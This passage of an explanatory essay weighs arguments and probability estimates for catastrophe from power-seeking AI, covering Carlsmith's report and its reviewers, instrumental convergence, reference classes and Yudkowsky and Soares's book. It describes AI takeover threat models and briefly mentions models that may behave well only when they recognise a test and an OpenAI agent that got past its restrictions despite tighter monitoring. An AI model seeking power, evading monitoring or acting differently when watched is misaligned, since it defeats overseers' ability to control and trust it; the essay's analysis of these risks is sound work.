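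The appendix also restates the argument as a list of ways things could go well, which gives a 95 per cent chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Soares objects that this doesn't help, because only one item on the list has to be true for humanity to be safe. A fairer comparison would be a chain in which survival requires several things to go right. In Soares's example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be modest might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which leaves a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares did not endorse those numbers, but they illustrate how a cautious person could get a 5 per cent chance of disaster from one chain and 77.5 per cent from another, depending on which outcome they split into steps.

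In replies that appear alongside the comments, Carlsmith writes that some predictions do require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and, soon after, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Others don't, and it takes skill to divide an argument where it naturally divides. If one underlying cause connects several steps, that cause should be its own step. Carlsmith thought the argument for catastrophe had at least two stages however it was written, because AI has to arrive and people then have to fail to survive it. Putting everything into one number can also hide how many things must go wrong.

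Carlsmith also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. This is a good objection, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the total chance of an outcome only if every step is necessary for it. But it applies to Carlsmith's chain too. A system might seek power without meeting all three opening conditions, or a laboratory might build one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the 5 per cent as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The chain also deliberately leaves out disasters that don't involve misaligned AIs seeking power, so it excludes most of what Kulveit and colleagues mean by gradual disempowerment.

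### Where Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked others to review the report, and most gave their own probability estimates. The reviewers included Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 77% | 75% |
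| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Aschenbrenner's estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet the two give the same probabilities for steps 2, 3 and 4. Aschenbrenner expected the technology later, thought people could correct their mistakes more easily, and suspected that AIs that took control might have values only slightly worse than ours, or even better. Arguing only about whether AI is dangerous might never have revealed where they agree and differ. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44 per cent, well below Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65 per cent. The gap is consistent with Kokotajlo's worry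 about the multiple-stage fallacy.

Thorstad's overall probability is one in five million. In the discussion of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one reader laughed at this figure and recommended training in how to set probabilities. Another replied that extreme numbers are fine in principle, since most of the millions of things that might happen won't, but suggested being more cautious about very low numbers in a chain than about very high ones. The arithmetic supports this, because raising one step from 0.1 to 1 per cent makes the overall probability ten times larger, whereas raising one from 99 to 99.9 per cent hardly changes it.

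Thorstad's reasons matter more than the exact figure. Three parts of Thorstad's series *Exaggerating the risks* discuss Carlsmith's report, and the main complaint is again that an AI could find power useful without seeking enough of it to disempower everyone. Thorstad's 2026 paper on instrumental convergence describes how badly misaligned an AI would have to be to seek that much power. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed that harm. Ordinary faults in training don't show that developers will build and release such a system. Steps 3 and 4 of the chain both depend on instrumental convergence, so a reader who accepts this criticism should assign both a lower probability.

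Carlsmith has since conceded that the discussion of instrumental convergence is among the weakest parts of the report. Carlsmith now sees no very clean argument that AIs would try to take over if they could not do so easily, only a list of reasons why it would be difficult to prevent them from trying. But Carlsmith still thinks the ease of takeover matters, just as most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. Thorstad's point is that whether an AI would attempt even an easy takeover depends on whether it had scruples about taking what belongs to others.

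Giving a single number for each step also hides its author's uncertainty. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that treating this uncertainty formally makes low-risk worlds more likely than people had believed. This can happen in the earlier six-step example if each step's true chance is still either 90 or 30 per cent, but the steps now vary independently. The average risk is 4.7 per cent, yet the risk is below 2 per cent in about two-thirds of the possible combinations, because a few very dangerous ones pull up the average. So we could reasonably expect to live in a fairly safe world and still worry about the average, since it includes the small chance that we don't.

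### Where a presumption comes from

People who start from a presumption don't have to multiply probabilities, but they do have to justify the presumption. Russell's complaint that sceptics have never explained why superintelligent machines would stay under control puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. A burden of proof is a rule about what to do when the evidence doesn't settle a question, and it can be sensible even if it doesn't match the probabilities. American courts presume that defendants are innocent because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, even though federal courts convicted about four in five of the defendants who went to trial in 2022.

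Governments could similarly require AI companies to demonstrate that a superintelligence is safe before building it, because extinction is irreversible. Someone could support this rule while putting the chance of disaster at 2 per cent. The rule therefore isn't evidence that disaster is likely, though defenders of the second-species argument sometimes treat it as if it were.

A presumption about probability has to come from somewhere else, usually from similar cases in the past. Statisticians call these cases a reference class, and the choice of class can determine the answer. If AI is a new species, the obvious precedent is what happened to gorillas. If it is a technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the precedents include electricity and the internet, and people have never lost control of their future to a machine. Someone who thinks of AI as a domesticated animal could point to Belyaev's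 foxes. The large classes differ from advanced AI in the way that matters most, because no earlier machine could plan against its owners, and the class that resembles it best, species that came to dominate the planet, includes only humans.

Bostrom instead tried to derive a presumption from the nature of goals, arguing that instrumental convergence gives us reason to see existential catastrophe as the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to test this argument on imagined agents with randomly chosen basic desires. These agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, protect their existing desires and keep more options open. Gallow finds no bias towards the other instrumental goals Bostrom lists, such as gathering resources, and concludes that the tendencies that do appear support Bostrom's conclusion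 weakly at best. Garfinkel's objection would apply even to a stronger result, since developers don't pick an AI's desires at random.

A presumption can also be hard to argue with. If a critic shows that training can shape an AI's motives, a defender can agree and still say that creating something more intelligent than ourselves is dangerous by default. Neither has said how much the critic's point should count. With a probability chain, the critic can lower the probability of one premise, and everyone can see how far the overall probability falls.

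### The message from aliens

Russell uses an analogy in *Human Compatible* to argue for taking the danger seriously. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. Ngo's retelling in *AGI safety from first principles* adds that people should prepare even if they doubt the message.

Rohin Shah replies that people can design AI but not aliens. The aliens in the email already have goals, which humanity can only discover and prepare for, whereas an AI's goals don't exist until someone trains it. This is a good reason not to transfer our fear of aliens directly to AI, but it reassures us only to the extent that developers can steer training.

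Shah's reply is consistent with Russell's practical conclusion and may even strengthen it. If we could influence what the aliens would want when they landed, we would have more reason to start work early. The comparison therefore supports preparing for advanced AI, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will probably go badly.

### Two illustrations

These two examples use simple numbers to show how the two methods fit together. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

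**Illustration 1: Ngo's premises as a chain.** Ngo ranked his four premises by confidence but gave no probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 that AIs become much more intelligent than people, 0.6 that they have large-scale goals, 0.7 that those goals are misaligned and 0.8 that the AIs gain control, each conditional on the earlier premises. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 30 per cent.

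People might lose control even if the second premise is false, for instance by coming to depend on AIs that have no large-scale goals. If the risk of this is 10 per cent in that case, it adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 3.6 percentage points, which brings the total to about 34 per cent. Halving the probability of the second premise to 0.3 would reduce the total to about 21 per cent, which is less than a halving. The risk from the main route would fall to about 15 per cent, but the risk from the other route would rise to 6.3 per cent because the second premise would be more likely to be false.

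**Illustration 2** shows how evidence can change a presumption. Suppose the gorilla story leads someone to presume a 70 per cent chance that humans will lose control. They then learn something that is three times as likely if humans will keep control as if they will lose it. Out of 100 possible futures, humans lose control in 70 and keep it in 30. If the evidence turns up in 20 per cent of the 70 (14 futures) and 60 per cent of the 30 (18 futures), the chance of losing control is now 14 out of 32, or about 44 per cent.

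Statisticians call a presumption used in this way a prior, meaning the probability someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence. Even a high prior can be revised. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would lower the 44 per cent to about 21. Someone who started at 30 per cent would drop to 12.5 per cent after the first piece, so people with different presumptions can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the risk.

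It is hard to judge how strong a piece of evidence is. Newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated attacks, but a model that recognised the test might behave well whether or not humans will keep control, so the result may be only weak evidence that they will. If good behaviour were only 1.2 times as likely in futures where humans keep control as in futures where they lose it, it would lower the 70 per cent presumption that they lose control to about 66 per cent.

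Chains depend on presumptions as well. Carlsmith and Soares each needed a starting presumption to judge how hard alignment would be. Their choice of which outcome to split into steps also reflected a view about whether disaster or survival requires more conditions to hold. Anyone who uses both methods should get the same answer from each. If someone presumes a 70 per cent risk but their own chain gives 34 per cent, either the chain leaves out some routes to disaster or the presumption relies too heavily on the gorilla analogy, and they can check which.

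### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states a conditional presumption with almost no room for doubt. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Their argument has several steps, but they don't assign a probability to each. Developers grow AIs instead of designing them, so they can't choose what the AIs will want. Training will leave a superintelligence with strange goals, and hardly any strange goals are best served by keeping people alive. The superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity. People also get only one attempt, because a failure with a system that can kill everyone would leave no one to try again.

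If we treated these as five independent claims and gave each a 95 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion would have a 77 per cent chance. For the conclusion to reach 95 per cent, each claim would need about 99. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this exercise, since they think some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path to them isn't. A beginner playing a chess champion can be confident that he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about drivers, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel wherever they are going. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can predict that an AI will need resources even if we can't predict its final goals.

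The chess comparison works because we know the champion is trying to win and that the game has only one winner. Both assumptions are disputed for AI. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review that Yudkowsky and Soares move too easily from the claim that an AI's goals will be imperfect to the claim that they will be bad enough that it would take over. He also thought they rely too heavily on the comparison with evolution.

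Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, focused on the claim that people get only one attempt. She thought this claim depended on AI becoming vastly more capable very suddenly, an assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares had done little to defend. If progress is more gradual, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and correct their methods before anyone builds a system that could kill everyone.

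Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even gradual progress has to cross a line between systems that could not kill everyone and systems that could, and that methods tested on one side may fail on the other. If superintelligence is possible, such a line must exist, but that doesn't show how often the methods would fail. In 2026, an OpenAI agent got past its restrictions even after the company had tightened its monitoring, but the company could still stop it, which gives some support to both sides.

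Yudkowsky and Soares compare present-day alignment research to alchemy. Their presumption would probably weaken if the field became more like chemistry, with a theory that let developers predict what an AI will want before they build it.
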